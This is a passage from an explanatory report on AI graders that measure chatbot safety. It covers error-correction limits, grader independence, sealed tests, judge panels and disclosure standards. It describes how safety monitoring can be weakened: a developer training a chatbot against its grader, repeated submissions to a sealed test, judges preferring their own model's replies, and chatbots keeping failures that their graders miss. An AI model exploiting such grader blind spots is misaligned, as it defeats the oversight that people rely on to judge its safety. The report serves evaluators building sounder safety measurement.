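In the example, ρ² is 0.40, so the limit is 1.68, or 672 labels. Grading a million more conversations would add the equivalent of only 17 labels.

If the grader disagrees with people at least as often as the chatbot has unsafe conversations, it can at most double the value of the human labels. If it disagrees only half as often as that, it can at most quadruple their value. These limits apply to every method that gives the right answer on average regardless of the grader's error rates.

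This is a problem for testing safe chatbots, because it is hard for a grader to make fewer mistakes than a chatbot that rarely fails. The table uses the example's sensitivity (83%) and specificity (95%) and varies the chatbot's failure rate.

| True unsafe rate | 400 labels plus the grader are worth at most |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 1,010 labels |
| 6% | about 670 labels |
| 1% | about 450 labels |
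| 0.1% | about 405 labels |

At a true rate of 1%, this grader raises nearly six false alarms for every unsafe conversation it catches, so its verdicts contain little information about the rate. The verdicts would still help find unsafe conversations, since a flagged conversation is much more likely to be unsafe than a random one.

Dorner and colleagues measured the gains in practice on exam questions and on comparisons of chatbots' answers, but not on safety. With yes-or-no verdicts, the value of the labels more than doubled only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability for each answer worked better than using a yes-or-no verdict. A guard model also produces a probability, so an evaluator should probably use that in the correction.

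Evaluators can avoid the limit by reusing labels from other chatbots, but they then have to assume that the grader errs in the same way on every chatbot. Dorner and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly even for a grader with high agreement. A grader that agrees with people on 95% of items can still score one chatbot up to 5 points too high and another up to 5 points too low. It could therefore reverse the order of two chatbots whose true rates differ by almost 10 points.

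All these methods estimate what the annotators would have said. If the annotators share a blind spot or follow a policy with a gap, the corrected score has the same fault.

### Keeping the grader separate

Developers run graders far more often than they can pay for human labels, so they have to rely on uncorrected scores between checks. Those scores are less misleading when the grader is independent.

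The most obvious way to keep the grader independent is to choose one from a different model family than the chatbot. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving a family of models for evaluation and keeping it out of every system under test. This removes a model's preference for its own replies, but they note that some bias may remain because the training data of different models overlaps. Using a separate family also doesn't prevent correlated errors on cases that are hard for all current models.

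A grader's independence depends on the source of its training labels as well as its model family. A grader built on Llama and a gate built on Qwen are not fully independent if both learned from labels by the same GPT model. An evaluator can ask where the labels came from, but the developer may not know their whole history. Human labels avoid this connection, but if the labelers for both models followed the same policy, both models can still miss harms that the policy leaves out.

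Evaluators can also keep the grader secret, as AILuminate did, along with the test conversations, so that developers can't train a chatbot on either. But secrecy has no effect on errors that the chatbot and the grader already share.

A sealed test also becomes less informative each time a developer gets a score from it. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a chatbot and each is tested in 1,000 conversations. If every version had a long-run measured unsafe rate of 2%, the lowest of the 20 scores would still be about 1.2% on average, by luck alone. The organizers can limit this effect by restricting the number of submissions or by testing the chosen version again on new conversations.

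Developers can also promise not to use the grader in training. To mean much, the promise has to cover filtering the training data and choosing between versions of the chatbot, as well as rewards. It should also cover close relatives of the grader, such as another classifier fine-tuned from the same model on similar labels. Even then, a chatbot trained against an unrelated classifier will tend to keep the failures that both classifiers miss. Reserving the best available classifier for grading may also mean giving up the one that would improve the chatbot most in training. A developer with two good classifiers can use one for training and filtering and reserve the other for grading.

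### Panels of graders

Several graders can vote on each conversation. If three graders each miss 20% of unsafe conversations and their misses are independent, a majority vote misses 10.4%. Correlated errors reduce this benefit. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, and at that level nine votes contain about as much information as 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)).

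Dietz and colleagues recommend excluding any judge's vote on a system related to it. This deals with self-preference, but different chatbots then face different panels. Suppose three companies each supply a chatbot and a judge, and one of the judges is unusually strict. That judge votes on both rival chatbots but not on its own company's chatbot, so its own company's chatbot will look safer. The evaluator could correct each panel's scores with human labels, or use only judges that are unrelated to all the chatbots.

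*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) shows how much a panel can disagree. The paper tests a small change to a model's weights, meant to restore safety that fine-tuning has eroded. The tests used single prompts from 15 public benchmarks, covering harmful requests, unnecessary refusals and general knowledge. Qwen3.5 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B labelled the replies, and each reply received the majority label.

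The three judges all agreed on only 22.4% of the 275,966 items, and pairs of judges agreed on 36% to 54%. These figures imply that a two-to-one vote decided about 72% of the items and that all three judges gave different labels on the remaining 6%. In those cases, a fixed order based on the judges' size decided the label. The two smaller judges outvoted the 27-billion-parameter one on about 27% of the items. Adding weaker judges to a strong one can therefore change a large share of the labels, though the smaller judges may have been right.

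The choice of judge could reverse the study's main finding. For some groups of models, the change improved safety according to one judge and reduced it according to another. Han and Takahashi therefore treat the majority labels as evidence of the effect's direction but not its exact size. But they had no human-labelled sample, so nobody knows whether the majority was right more often than the best single judge. They also list replies that open with a refusal but that the majority labelled as harmful, and replies that open with instructions but that it labelled as refusals.

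The panel was not fully independent either. Some of the tested systems were built from two of its members, Qwen3.5 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some versions of the method also used the panel's labels to work out how to change the weights. If this had inflated the results, those versions should have done especially well. But on the small Llama models, the main version that used the panel's labels improved safety by 7.1 points, compared with 8.5 for its counterpart that didn't. This is only weak evidence against inflation, because the versions also differ in other ways.

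A panel is more useful when the evaluator keeps the individual votes. Split votes show which conversations people should read first, and the share of "unsafe" votes can serve as the grader's score in prediction-powered inference. People still need to read some unanimous cases, because graders that agree can all be wrong. The same applies to AILuminate's group of graders.

### New labels after a major change

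Every measure so far leaves some shared errors in place, and we can only find out how much they matter by having people label a new sample. Testing the grader on an older chatbot is a poor substitute. Dietz and colleagues point out that researchers usually test automated evaluators on the systems available when the data was collected, then rely on them to judge later systems that work differently.

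Evaluators need new labels when the chatbot gets a new underlying model, gate or set of instructions, when its users become very different, or when the grader changes. Companies can update a hosted model without changing its name, so evaluators should regularly rerun the grader on a fixed set of labelled conversations. This would reveal a change in the grader, but not a change in how well it grades a new chatbot.

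The sample also has to be large enough for the question. If people read 400 conversations and find 4 unsafe ones, the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, they would have to read about 3,800 random conversations before the change and 3,800 after it. Smaller changes in rare harms may be impossible to detect at a reasonable cost with either the labels or the grader.

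### What developers should disclose

Readers can judge a grader's independence only if the developer describes the grader. Many companies' reports on their AI models leave out basic details of how tests worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a reporting standard for tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models, written after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

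Under the standard, developers who use a model as a grader should describe the base model and any modifications, explain the grading process, and state whether they compared the grader with people or other automated graders. More general items also apply to chatbots, including the exact version tested, the safety measures active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the results.

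McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard covers the quality of reporting, not of the tests. A developer could meet the item on comparisons by reporting that two related classifiers agree. The checklist also has no item on whether the grader was used to train or filter the tested system. Naming the grader's base model and the active safety measures would reveal some connections, but not a shared teacher or the use of the grader as a reward.

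A report on a chatbot's conversations therefore needs a few more details. The table shows what a developer could publish for the example with 400 labels. The entries about the gate and the training are invented.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| What the grader read | The whole conversation, with one verdict for each |
| Measured unsafe rate | 900 of 10,000, or 9.0% |
| Human labels | 400 random conversations from the same test: 20 flagged by both, 4 by people only, 18 by the grader only, 358 by neither |
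| Corrected rate | 5.75%, with a 95% interval from 3.9% to 7.6% |
| Method of correction | Prediction-powered inference with the best weight |
| Gate | A different classifier, active during the test; it blocked 210 replies |
| Use of the grader in development | None in rewards or data filtering; used once to choose between two versions |
| Shared sources | Grader and gate have different base models, but both learned from labels by the same model |

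Readers can redo the correction from the four counts. They would also see from the last row that the gate and the grader may miss the same harm, although the correction based on the human sample already accounts for those shared misses in the overall rate.

Full disclosure conflicts with keeping a grader secret. When details would be dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that party's statement in the report. The organizers of a sealed test could do the same with their grader's identity, error rates and label sources.
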